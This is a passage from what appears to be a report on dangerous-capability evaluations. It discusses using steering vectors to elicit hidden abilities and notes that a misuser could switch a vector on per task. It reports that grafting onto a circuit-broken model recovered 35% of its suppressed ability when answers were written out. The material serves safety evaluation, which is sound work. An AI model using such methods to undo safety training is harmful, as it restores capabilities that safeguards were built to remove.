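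Steering can help evaluators decide where to spend a fine-tuning budget, since making a vector from a few examples takes little more compute than running the model. A gain from steering is a reason to fine-tune straight away, but the lack of one is not a reason to cancel fine-tuning when the model is close to the capability threshold.

Steering can also damage a model. Raj's vectors made models worse at school mathematics, and a dangerous project might need arithmetic as well as biology. A misuser could switch the vector on for one task and off for the next, so damage on unrelated tasks doesn't cancel the gain, but damage within the dangerous task does matter. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they looked only at the model's choice of answer letter. When the model had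 to write out its answers, much of the text was incoherent, and true recovery was 35%. Evaluators should therefore score the steered model on the complete dangerous task, with the vector on only for the steps where it helps.
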